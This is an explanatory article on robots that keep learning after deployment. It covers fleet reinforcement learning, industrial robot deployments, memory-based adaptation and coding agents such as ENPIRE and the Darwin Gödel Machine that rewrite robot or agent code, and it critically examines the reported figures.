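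A frozen policy, however, cannot adapt its weights to conditions its training did not cover. One of the arms in *DayDreamer* stood near large windows and had trained after sunset. At sunrise, strong light fell across the bins and the arm's performance collapsed. It kept learning, recovered in about five hours and then did better than before. To prepare for changes in lighting, As and colleagues varied the brightness and position of the lamps in their simulator. This is quicker and safer, provided that somebody anticipates the problem. Smith and colleagues argue that engineers cannot easily foresee every situation a robot may meet, and that a policy trained only in simulation is limited to its experience there.

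## Robot fleets that learn from shared experience

Robots in a fleet that shares experience learn from one another's attempts as well as their own. A problem that one robot meets once in 96 hours turns up about once an hour in a fleet of 96. The robots run copies of one policy, send their recordings to a central computer called the learner, and receive new weights after it has trained on the recordings from all of them.

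### The cycle

1. Every robot runs the current policy and records what it senses and does.
2. At the end of an attempt, it uploads the recording with a label for success or failure.
3. The learner adds the recording to a shared store and trains on samples from the store.
4. The learner publishes the new weights.
5. Each robot switches to them, usually between attempts, and carries on.

A fleet runs the same loop of acting and training as a single robot, but across many machines. Experience and new policies can move between the robots and the learner quickly. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 16 robots in which a finished attempt typically reached the learner in 41 seconds and a new policy reached a robot in 38.

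Sharing weights works only if the policy can tell situations apart. Suppose the two grippers shared their single weight and took turns, A with objects that need a force of 2 and B with objects that need 6. The weight would eventually swing between about 3.3 and 4.7, making the grip too firm for A's objects and too weak for B's. A fleet's policy avoids this because it receives camera images and an instruction, so the same weights can produce different movements for a freezer door and a teapot.

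Robots also work at different speeds and break down at different times. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a run with 96 robots in which a typical attempt took 0.6 minutes on the fastest robot and 4.2 on the slowest. The researchers replayed the recorded timings and found that the fleet would have collected only 33 per cent as many attempts if every robot had been required to finish one before each policy update. They therefore let each robot continue at its own pace, so the learner trains on recordings from several versions of the policy.

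Something in that fleet failed every 22 minutes on average, but only the affected robots stopped, and the fleet lost 1.3 per cent of its working time to faults. Restarting a robot is risky because a movement that the policy computed just before the crash may arrive after the restart, when the arm is somewhere else. The software labels every request and reply with the identity of the process that sent the request, so the restarted robot can discard a movement requested by the old process.

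### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues at the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Columbia University built Learning While Deploying, a system that trains a single policy for eight tasks on two-armed AGIBOT G1 robots. Four are grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer and moving a misplaced item to the right shelf. The other four are brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box, each of which takes three to five minutes. The starting policy is π0.5, a successor to the VLA π0.

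Training has an offline and an online stage. The offline stage uses 652.5 hours of stored recordings: 336.6 hours of human demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies, and 187.9 hours of sessions in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. In the online stage, the 16 robots practise for four hours, which adds about 60 robot-hours. About half of each training batch comes from these new recordings, so an hour of recent practice influences training much more than an hour of old data. People watch the robots and can take over to correct them.

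The robots receive a reward of 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 at every other step. They act 30 times a second, so four minutes of tea-making takes about 7,200 steps and earns at most one reward. Wang and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9999, which makes a success 7,200 steps away worth 0.49 now. With a γ of 0.99, it would be worth practically nothing.

The policy outputs its movements in one-second chunks, and the critic scores each chunk as a whole. During offline training on the long tasks, each critic update looks ten chunks ahead, so the effect of a success on the critic's scores spreads back ten seconds per update instead of one.

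### Why rare successes matter

To score a movement, the learner also needs a value for the situation that follows it. Smith and colleagues' walking robot took this from the critic's score for the policy's own next action. Wang and colleagues train another network, V, to predict the whole spread of scores that the critic gives to the movements recorded in that situation. V divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 201 levels and gives each level a probability. The target for the critic is then

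y = r + γᴴ · quantile_τ(V(s′))

where r is the reward during the chunk, H is its 30 steps, and s′ is the next situation. The τ-quantile is the lowest level that has at least a fraction τ of the probability at or below it.

Suppose many robots are about to close the juicer's lid. In 70 per cent of the recordings they push it down at a slant, which the critic scores at 0.1. In the other 30 per cent they line it up first, which scores 0.9. The average is 0.34, which suggests that this is a poor situation. The quantile is 0.1 if τ is 0.5, but 0.9 if τ is 0.8. The value of 0.9 is the better guide to what a robot can achieve from there, because the recordings already include the successful movement. Using it also gives full credit to the earlier steps that brought the robot to the lid, even though most attempts then went wrong.

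Too much optimism is dangerous, since overrated actions are what started the downward spiral that As and colleagues observed. The software therefore lowers τ when V is uncertain:

τ = τ_base − 0.3 · (spread of V)

The spread is 0 if all of V's probability is on one level and 1 if it is divided equally among all 201. The researchers set τ_base to 0.6 offline and 0.9 online. In the lid example the spread is 0.12, so τ is about 0.57 offline and 0.87 online. The value of the situation therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.9 once the robots begin to practise.

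A high quantile could also favor movements that succeeded by luck. The method partly guards against this because the critic averages the results of similar movements, while the quantile compares different ones.

Wang and colleagues overstate the contrast when they argue that a single number would average out rare successes, because the single-number method they compare with already leans towards the higher scores. They also prove that, for a fixed τ and under ideal conditions, learning the whole distribution and then taking a quantile gives the same result as learning the quantile directly. In practice, learning the distribution helps because τ can differ between situations, and their offline results fit this explanation. The average score was 0.84 with the single-number method, 0.84 with a distribution and a constant τ, and 0.88 with a distribution and a variable τ. The gap was larger after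 online training, when the full method scored 0.91 on the long tasks and the single-number method scored 0.78.

### How the critic's gradient changes the policy

A policy like π0.5 starts each movement from random numbers and corrects them in several small steps until they form a usable sequence of joint positions. The critic can score the finished movement and provide a gradient, ∇ₐQ, which shows how the score would change if each number in the movement were slightly different. If the score rises as the wrist turns further left, the gradient points left.

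The learner then has to find weights that produce the better movement. Passing the gradient back through the policy's whole series of corrections takes a lot of computation and is unstable, so Wang and colleagues use a method called adjoint matching. They keep a fixed copy of the policy from when it had only imitated demonstrations. The learner generates a movement with this copy, computes the critic's gradient at the end, and works backwards to find how each correction should have differed. It then trains the current policy to make those changes, one correction at a time.

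In the ideal case, the new policy is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_copy(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

with λ set to 2. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so every movement keeps its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. If the copy lines up the lid 30 per cent of the time, the formula raises this to 39 per cent. That is a modest change, but a four-minute attempt contains about 240 movements. A movement that the copy would never make stays at zero however highly the critic scores it, which keeps the policy close to what people demonstrated.

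During online training, the learner updates only the smaller network that generates movements, while the vision-language part of the policy stays frozen. The critic and V stay on the central computer.

### What the 95 per cent measures

Wang and colleagues compared their method with three others, all starting from π0.5.

| Method | Training data besides demonstrations | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
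|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | none | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with human corrections | about 60 robot-hours | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, two rounds | about 120 robot-hours | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, offline stage | 316 stored hours | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, both stages | 316 stored hours and about 60 robot-hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

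Online practice made the largest difference on the long tasks. On the grocery tasks, every method except plain imitation scored at least 0.95, which left little room for improvement. After practice, the robots also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than with the policy that only imitated demonstrations.

The 0.95 that the paper calls an average success rate combines two kinds of score. A grocery attempt either succeeds or fails. For a long task, human judges give each step 1 point if it goes well, half a point if it has a small flaw or needs a single retry, and no points if it fails. A robot that made one small slip in every six-step attempt would score 0.92, and so would one that failed one step completely in every second attempt. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 0.91 for the long tasks how often the robot got the tea to the table.

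The comparison with RECAP also involves unequal data. RECAP had twice as much new practice, but it did not have the 316 hours of stored attempts and deliberate failures. Part of the difference may come from those recordings rather than the learning method.

### Failures that select what to imitate

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and Infinigence AI, presents an approach called Collective Experience Learning. The robots imitate their own successes, and their failures determine which successes they imitate most. The approach does not use a critic.

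Each policy handled one task and started from π0. The researchers first trained it on human demonstrations, then on corrections by people who took over from the robots. After that, the robots practised without further demonstrations or corrections. An operator labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

Suppose a robot fails to put the second flower into a vase. The software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It describes each moment by the camera images and joint positions, then searches the stored successes for similar stretches. Robots do the same thing at different speeds, so a matching stretch may last up to twice as long as the failed one. The software selects the ten successful attempts that match best and extends each matching stretch by a second at each end. In this example, it found attempts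 in which the second flower went in.

Every successful chunk of movement has a priority w, which determines how often the learner trains on it. After each failure the software applies

w ← 0.88w + overlap

The overlap is 1 if the chunk lies entirely within a matching stretch and 0 if it lies outside all of them. A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. One matching failure raises this to 1.44, while the priority of an unmatched chunk falls to 0.44, so the learner trains on the matched chunk about three times as often as on the unmatched one. If the robots stop failing at that point in the task, the matched chunk's priority halves after five or six failures elsewhere. The learner never imitates the failed movements.

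A simplified model in the paper shows why practice should concentrate on weak points. If a task consists of independent stages with failure rates φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the chance of completing it is the product (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)⋯. To a first approximation, one more successful example from a stage improves this chance in proportion to φ², so an example from a stage that fails 30 per cent of the time helps nine times as much as one from a stage that fails 10 per cent of the time. The calculation supports the method only if the search finds the weak stages, and it may miss one when the mistake comes long before the end. If a badly placed charger stops the lid from closing a minute later, the three seconds in the query will show the lid and not the earlier mistake.

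Collective Experience Learning can only imitate movements that some robot has already made successfully, so it has nothing to retrieve if the whole fleet fails at a step. In Learning While Deploying, by contrast, the critic's gradient can point towards a slightly different movement that no robot has tried, although the critic may be wrong about it.

### Results with up to 96 robots

The researchers tested each final policy 120 times, on two robots that had not taken part in training.

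| Task | Robots in training | Success before fleet practice (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 97.5 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2 | 98.3 |

These figures count complete attempts, unlike the scores for tea and cocktails. To package a phone, the robot has to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and the phone into a box in the right order and close the lid, which takes two to three minutes. Remote human operators succeeded in 75 per cent of their attempts, with individual success rates ranging from 25 to 95 per cent.

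Human help accounts for much of the final performance. Average success over the five tasks was 36.3 per cent after demonstrations and 81.0 per cent after human corrections. Fleet practice then raised it to 97.3 per cent.

Larger fleets generally did better. For phone packaging, the success rate was 50.8 per cent with 4 robots, 70.8 with 8, 86.7 with 16, 92.5 with 32, 95.0 with 64 and 98.3 with 96. The last increase, from 114 successes to 118, could be chance, but the overall trend is clear. Each robot practised for the same length of time in every fleet, so larger fleets also produced more data. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having many different robots from the effect of more hours of practice. Sixteen robots that practised six times as long might have done as well as 96.

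With the smallest fleet tested, the policy finished worse than it started in all five tasks. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. The settings also mattered. When the researchers switched off the search and trained evenly on all successes, a fleet of 16 reached only 64.2 per cent at phone packaging, down from 79.2 per cent at the start. Imitating its own successes is therefore not enough to ensure that a fleet improves.

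The researchers call the approach scalable because a larger fleet does not need more experts to demonstrate or correct movements. However, it does need more operators to reset the scene and judge the result of each attempt. During the 96-robot run, operators did this for nearly 10,000 attempts in less than seven hours.

### Learning in rounds

π∗0.6, which Physical Intelligence presented in 2025, learns from experience by a method called RECAP. The robots collect a batch of attempts with a fixed policy, engineers train a new policy on the batch, and the robots use that policy to collect the next batch.

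Training starts with a value network, which estimates how well an attempt is going. The software compares its estimates at two moments to calculate the advantage of the movement between them:

advantage = rewards in between + V(later) − V(now)

If V rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and there is no reward in between, the advantage is 0.15. If V falls to 0.35, the advantage is −0.05. In Wang and colleagues' version, the 30 per cent of movements with the highest advantage get a positive label and the others get a negative one. Movements from human corrections always get a positive label. The policy then learns to reproduce all the movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label.

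The policy can learn from failures this way without copying them, but a label shows only whether a recorded movement was good, while the critic's gradient shows how to improve it. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and add that training in rounds is slow to take in new experience. But rounds let engineers test each policy before deploying it. Learning While Deploying publishes a new policy every 50 training steps, too often for anyone to run 120 trials on each.

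Both AGIBOT teams found that their own method beat RECAP. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, RECAP averaged 85.8 per cent over the five tasks, close to the 85.0 per cent of RLT, which learned on a single robot. But both teams tested their own adaptations of RECAP, so these are not results for π∗0.6. In the second comparison, RECAP trained for one round, while the original uses several. It also trained on only about 1,400 phone-packaging attempts, while the 96-robot fleet had nearly 10,000. The fairest available comparison is with a fleet of 16, which reached 86.7 per cent at phone packaging, compared with RECAP's 75.0.

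GigaBrain-0.7 (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a VLA from the company GigaAI, combines learning from stored experience with online learning. After training on demonstrations, it learns offline from recordings in which people stepped in to correct it. These recordings also train a progress discriminator, a network that estimates how far a task has advanced and detects whether something has gone wrong. The online stage combines the discriminator's output with a success label for each part of the task, so the robot receives frequent rewards, whereas a robot in Learning While Deploying may wait four minutes for one. A small policy and critic then make further adjustments.

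All the robots in each AGIBOT fleet were the same model, whereas GigaBrain-0.7 shares experience between robots with different bodies. Ye and colleagues first trained it on about 37,000 hours of recordings, including about 20,500 from 16 types of physical robot. They converted all the recordings to a common format with fixed places for the left arm, right arm, head, waist and base, and marked any parts a robot lacked. Most of the network that generates movements is the same for every robot, but each type has its own small input and output sections.

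### What "deployed" means in these experiments

All these systems learn from what their developers call deployment, but the term does not necessarily mean work for customers. In *Learning while Deploying*, it means running the current policy on the fleet. Wang and colleagues describe their grocery tasks as realistic store scenarios, but they name no shop or customer, and each online experiment lasted four hours. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* were at a single data-collection site, where the whole fleet paused for an hour for the operators' lunch.

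Ye and colleagues list "in-house robot deployments" among their sources of training data, which suggests that the developer used its own robots on its own premises. Wang and colleagues credit π∗0.6 with substantial gains on real-world tasks. In robotics, "real-world" usually means that the robots were physical rather than simulated, so the term does not establish that a customer was involved.

The AGIBOT results are good evidence that a fleet can improve a shared policy within hours on physical machines. But they do not come from places where customers rearrange the shelves and nobody is there to reset the scene after a failure. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their learning method does not explicitly account for safety. A robot that knocks over a glass receives the same reward of 0 as one that runs out of time.

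### Acting on another robot's experience

The two test robots packaged phones correctly in 118 of 120 attempts with no previous experience of their own. Their policy was learned from people's demonstrations and corrections and from the practice of 96 other robots. Even robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear, so the result also shows that the policy can work on machines it was not trained on.

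Robots receive updated policies by ordinary file transfer. In Learning While Deploying, the learner sends the same weights to all 16 robots, and each robot loads them before its next attempt. The policy does not copy itself, unlike Chang and Lipson's self-replicating network.

In Collective Experience Learning, the policy runs on cloud servers rather than on the robots. The robots send images and joint positions to the servers over a fast connection and receive movement commands in return. The learner sends new weights to the servers every 500 training steps, so a robot can start to behave differently although nothing stored inside it has changed.

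Tracing a movement to its origin is harder in a fleet than with the grippers, where each weight depended only on objects the robot had handled itself. One robot's failure can raise the priority of a second robot's success, and a third robot then acts on the result. The software in *Learning from Fleet Experience* labels every movement it sends out with the policy version. The label identifies the weights responsible, but not which of the thousands of attempts used to train them led to the movement.

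The people who ran the fleet chose the task, supplied the robots' starting behaviour, and decided which attempts counted as successes, but they did not write these movements or demonstrate them during fleet practice. Their mistakes can spread as easily as the robots' skills. If an operator repeatedly accepts boxes with badly closed lids, the learner will treat those movements as examples to imitate, and every robot that uses the policy may begin to close boxes badly.

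## Learning robots in everyday service

Robots in everyday service, unlike the research fleets of 16 and 96 robots, work among people who are busy with other things, and those who rely on them may not want the robots' behaviour to change without warning. Companies use "learning" to mean different things. Some retrain the robots' network every week on central computers, some let a worker correct the robot on the spot, and some finish all training before the robot starts work.

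### Google's waste-sorting robots

The best-documented case is a fleet of 23 robots that Google and its sister company Everyday Robots used to sort waste in three office buildings in 2021 and 2022. Office workers often put things in the wrong bin, and the robots, each with one arm on a mobile base, had to move the misplaced items to the recycling, compost or landfill bin. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes two years of work and 9,527 hours of robot experience.

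About once a second, the robot chose its next movement by comparing many possibilities in software. It generated 128 random movements, and its critic estimated how likely each was to lead to a correct sort. It then generated another 128 near the best 13 and carried out the best of the new set. In symbols,

π(o) = argmax_a Q_θ(o, a)

which means "the action a with the highest score Q". The robot had no separate policy network, so the engineers changed its behaviour by changing the critic's 1.43 million parameters.

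The robots needed some early successes to have rewards to learn from. The engineers wrote a simple script for picking up any object, which succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. They ran it in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised at 20 waste stations that people filled and reshuffled. They also trained a policy in simulation. The robots still rarely completed a sort, so the engineers set 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from grasping any object to sorting.

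After that, the system improved in weekly rounds, with all the robots using the same version of the network each week. People looked at images of the classroom attempts and marked whether the robot had sorted an object, and these marks served as the reward. Central computers then trained the network on everything collected so far, mixed equally with simulated attempts. Software scored the saved versions on recordings kept out of training, and the engineers installed the best one on every robot. A robot's weights therefore never changed while it was sorting. The robots did, however, map each new building to find their way around.

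Most of the experience came from the classrooms, which produced 540,000 attempts in four months. The offices contributed 32,500, about 6 per cent of the total, because their bins filled slowly, especially during the pandemic. Staff also recreated the most common office scenes in the classrooms, where the robots could practise them repeatedly.

On nine difficult scenes modelled on the offices, the final policy sorted 84 per cent of the misplaced objects, compared with 67 per cent for a policy trained only in simulation. Real experience helped, but the team did not test how much of the gain came from the offices.

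In the offices, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53, 52 and 39 per cent in three periods of 104 to 165 days. The lowest figure is from the last period, when more people had returned and the bins held a wider range of objects, so it does not mean that training had made the policy worse. These figures also do not show improvement on the job, since no robots with frozen weights worked alongside for comparison. It is unclear how many visits the percentages are based on, because Herzog and colleagues give a total of 3,803 visits to waste stations, but their figures for the three periods add up to only 343.

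The last period ended in August 2022, and Alphabet, the parent company, closed Everyday Robots as a separate unit in early 2023. Herzog and colleagues considered the heavy reliance on classrooms a limitation and hoped later systems would learn more from ordinary work.

### Robots that workers correct on the spot

Former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team founded Reimagine Robotics in 2025 to let workers teach robots directly. The company's August 2026 press release describes a worker who shows the robot a task, watches it try and corrects its mistakes (Reimagine Robotics, 2026). At a plastics business, its robots tend 3D printers overnight by removing print beds, opening latches and pressing buttons. The customer's own staff then automated the washing, curing and drying of the printed parts. At a second site, three robots take apart used hard drives to recover valuable materials.

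The company says that during the hard-drive project it cut the time needed to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to ten minutes. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this, and Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* repeats the company's press release without any independent test. The ten-minute figure also doesn't measure how often a behaviour works afterwards.

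The release does not explain what a correction changes. The software might retrain a network, store the demonstration as an example, or alter one step in a written sequence. Storing an example can leave the robot's other skills unchanged, while retraining risks catastrophic forgetting. The worker approves the new behaviour by watching it, which catches obvious mistakes but not a fault that occurs once in 200 attempts.

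### AGIBOT's robots on a tablet line

AGIBOT, whose robots made up both research fleets, announced in November 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning on a pilot line at Longcheer Technology, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), AGIBOT claimed that robots there learned new skills in tens of minutes, completed every task over long runs, and needed only brief retraining when the product changed. Its chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, earlier led the work on HIL-SERL, which took one to six hours to learn assembly tasks. KMJournal, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the robots learn in ten minutes and do so on site, without central servers. All of this comes from the company or from reports about it, and AGIBOT described the conditions as "near-production".

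In 2026, AGIBOT's G2 robots began regular work at Longcheer. They take tablets from a conveyor, place them in testing machines and sort the good ones from the faulty ones. In April, AGIBOT (2026) attributed their performance to simulation, reinforcement learning and computing on the robot. It presented these as ways to shorten installation and keep production stable, and did not mention learning during shifts.

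Longcheer's requirements also make such learning unlikely. Soha's *Chuyện lạ trong một nhà máy ở Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, describes more than four months of preparation. The developers did 90 per cent of their testing on a digital copy of the line, then adjusted the robots on a secondary line. A week of trials followed on the main line while it was idle, and a robot could join production only after at least eight hours without a stoppage. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics division, said he could not accept robots interrupting the line. A robot whose weights changed after these trials would be running a policy that had not passed them.

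The robots can still adjust their movements, which doesn't require the policy's weights to change. Li said a G2 handles a crooked tablet either by straightening it first or by picking it up at an angle and setting it down straight.

In June, eight robots worked for six days on a public livestream. After two days, their success rate was 99.97 per cent over 23,384 tasks, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智元「精靈G2」到龍旗科技工廠直播「上班」，負責平板產線質檢* (2026). Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) gives AGIBOT's figures for all six days as 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99 per cent. Allowing for rounding, the robots failed six to eight times in the first two days and at most three times in the next four.

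An AGIBOT project director gave an explanation for the early failures that does not involve learning. On the first afternoon, the conveyor did not respond in time to a robot's request, so the previous tablet had not moved on. The robot followed its preset procedure, which did not allow for a late conveyor, and put the next tablet down on top of the previous one. The director called this friction between two industrial systems, not a robot error.

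Gasgoo notes that the published material omits how long the robots take to recover from a fault and how many engineers support them. In late November, IT之家's *智元：精灵 G2 机器人在龙旗科技产线正式承担喇叭 BOX 安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026) reported AGIBOT's announcement that a G2 had also begun fitting speaker units at Longcheer. This is precision assembly, so reinforcement learning may play a larger part in it than in moving tablets.

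### Unitree's plan for "self-evolving" robots

In October 2026 Unitree, the Chinese company that made the four-legged robots in several of the earlier experiments, presented a plan called Unitree Rehearsal. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* describes the planned cycle. AI agents would search for research papers, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The best results would go to physical robots. A separate evaluation system would score them for the next round, with human help where necessary.

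TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots would improve without any input from engineers, but that people will still give feedback and assess performance. The plan automates the company's development work and does not describe a customer's robot changing itself during a shift. That robot would presumably change only when it received new software.

Xataka calls the project mainly a proof of concept because Unitree has not yet shown how efficient the method is or how well the skills transfer. In November, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, acknowledged in Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) that automated self-improvement has progressed more slowly in robotics than in large AI models. He also thought Unitree could manage a test with 10,000 robots.

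### A frozen network with a growing memory

Skylark Labs develops AI for defence and other dangerous work. Its paper *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose networks stay frozen, rather than being retrained, once it leaves the laboratory. Everything it learns afterwards goes into a separate memory made of "competence capsules", each of which records a skill and the situation in which the robot should use it.

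1. A vision-language model divides the task into skills.
2. For each skill, the software retrieves the capsule that best matches the current scene.
3. It adapts the stored movement to the positions and shapes of the objects, and the robot carries it out.
4. The software checks whether the movement succeeded.
5. If it did, and the situation was somewhat unfamiliar, the software stores the adapted version as a new capsule.

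The robot classifies a scene as somewhat unfamiliar using the frozen policy's confidence and the scene's distance from anything in memory. Suppose a robot has capsules for grasping cups and encounters a thermos flask. If an adapted cup grasp works, the robot stores it and can start from it with the next flask. Storing a capsule takes one run of the network and one entry in memory. The robot can do this on its own computer, without gradient descent, a connection to a server or an operator's approval.

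The developers tested the method on variations of familiar tasks, and the success rate rose from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent as the memory grew. In a separate simulation, learning later tasks lowered success on earlier ones by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Low forgetting would be expected when new capsules do not overwrite old ones, but the memory has a fixed size, so the software has to merge some capsules and let others fade. The developers used data they had collected themselves, and no outside group appears to have repeated the tests.

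The robot learns only from success. Singh and colleagues leave for future work how to correct failures and how to handle tasks unlike any the robot already knows. If the software mistakes a loose grip for a firm one during the check in step 4, it will store the loose grip as a skill.

### What changes after installation

| System | What changes | Where the update takes place | How often | Who approves it |
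|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's waste sorters | critic's weights; map of the building | central computers (weights) | weekly (weights) | engineers, guided by an automatic score |
| Reimagine Robotics | behaviour, by an undisclosed method | not stated | when a worker teaches or corrects the robot | the worker |
| AGIBOT, pilot line | learned skill, presumably weights | on site, according to CCTV | when the task or product changes | not stated |
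| AGIBOT, tablet line | apparently nothing during shifts | – | – | Longcheer, before the robots start |
| Unitree (plan only) | control code and trained skills | simulation, then test robots | every development round | evaluation system, with people where necessary |
| Skylark Labs (experiments) | stored capsules | on the robot | after a success in an unfamiliar situation | the robot's own software |

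### Whether a robot can acquire behaviour when no weight changes

The gripper example can be adapted to test this. Suppose a third gripper's weight stays at 0 for good, but the robot stores a picture of every object it handles, together with the force that the object needed. When it meets an object, it finds the most similar picture and uses the force recorded with it. The first time it meets a heavy box, it has nothing to look up and starts with a force of 0. The next time, it starts with 6. It has responded differently to the same observation because of what happened in between, so it has learned. In symbols, its policy is

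a = π_θ(o, M)

where θ stays fixed and the memory M grows.

The robot's designers had built in the ability to look up the number 6, but the number itself came from the box and was in neither the code nor the weights. One could object that the robot only used a built-in ability, but the same objection would apply to the original grippers, whose designers had built in the rule for changing w.

The two kinds of storage differ in more practical ways. After three trials, robot A's weight of 1.75 combined all three results, so nobody could remove one without recalculating the rest. A memory keeps each experience separate, so an engineer can find the record behind a bad grip and delete it. But the frozen network limits what the robot can learn from its records. If the network represents a full box and an empty one identically, the robot will retrieve the same record for both, however many it has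 stored. Training the weights could teach it to notice the label that distinguishes the boxes.

A robot's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. If its memory keeps growing, it could pass a factory's tests on Monday and handle the same part differently on Friday. To preserve the tested behaviour, the factory would have to freeze the memory too.

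## Coding agents that rewrite a robot's software

Replacing a robot's code changes how it behaves, even if its weights and memory are frozen. Language models have written some of this code since 2022, and in 2026 several research groups used coding agents to revise it repeatedly after robots failed at a task. Coding agents are language models with software that lets them edit files, run programs and inspect the results.

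### Programs written from instructions

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used a language model to turn written commands into short robot programs. For a command to move right until an apple comes into view, the model wrote:

```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

The researchers had supplied a function that finds objects, a function that moves the robot, and examples of commands with matching code. The model could combine the functions in new ways and write others when it needed them. Before a program ran, software checked that it didn't import other code or contain certain risky calls.

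The robot followed instructions that no person had written, but the method had no step for revising a program after a failure. Later systems returned the result to the model so that it could try again, which can be slow. The project page *Robotics Harness Optimization* cites an earlier system that called a language model up to 66 times in a single attempt. In *RHO*, the paper behind that page, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) use a coding agent to rewrite and test the program in a simulator before the robot receives it. The code no longer changes after that.

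### Proving that a change helps, or testing it

A program that rewrites itself can break itself, so it needs a way to decide which changes to make. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) required a mathematical proof that a change is worth making. His machine is a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with one program that does its task and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its surroundings. A utility function defines success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

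The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any of the old code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that switching now would give higher utility than waiting for an even better program. People still choose the goal. *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's short history of AI, describes the utility function as "user-defined".

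Suppose a gripper of this kind searches for a proof that changing the 0.5 in its rule, w ← w + 0.5(target − w), to 1 would help. If its axioms state that every object needs the same force, it can find one, because w will be right after one trial. If the axioms don't specify which objects come next, there may be no proof, and the gripper has to keep 0.5 even if 1 would work better.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. For the gripper, this would mean trying both numbers on 20 objects and keeping the better one, which might still do worse on the next 20. Their system improves a coding agent and has no robot. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats four steps:

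1. Software picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Software tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. It could edit individual lines where the first agent had to replace whole files, and it made several attempts at a task and chose the best. When the original agent did all the editing in a comparison run, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. The archive helped too. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower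 than their parents, and a stricter rule would have discarded them.

The agents could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the weights of their language model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### How ENPIRE automates robot research

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied this cycle of editing and testing to physical robots. The team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent.

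A program can run a thousand tests in a row without help, but a robot needs someone to put the objects back and judge the result. In the first stage, coding agents therefore write software to do both jobs. To build the reset routine, they combine ready-made tools for finding objects, planning movements and gripping. For the success check, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the check has to be. The agent's check for inserting a pin combines the camera image, the height of the gripper and the measured force. People assess the software and the agents refine it. After that, agents can use the reset routine, the success check and the safety limits, but can't edit them.

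In the second stage, the agents rewrite the code that trains the robot. They read research papers, propose a change, run the resulting policy on the robot and study the recordings. They may use imitation, reinforcement learning or a program without a neural network. In one series of experiments with pins, they tried more than 80 ideas. One of the most useful was to penalise the reinforcement learner for straying from demonstrated movements, which added 10.8 percentage points to the average success rate. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page also shows a 12.5-point rise labelled "Re-evaluate", which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from measuring again.

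The agents share their work through Git, a system that programmers use to record versions of code and merge changes. People wrote the prompt given to every agent, which sets the goal of succeeding in 50 consecutive episodes and instructs the agent to monitor the others' work, use it and contribute its own. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless write that the agents copy successful methods from each other "spontaneously".

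The agents can pass lessons from one task to another as text. After the pin experiments, they summarized which training methods had worked. New agents received this summary, but not the old recordings or weights, and achieved a high success rate at fitting graphics cards into a motherboard.

### What the 99 per cent measures

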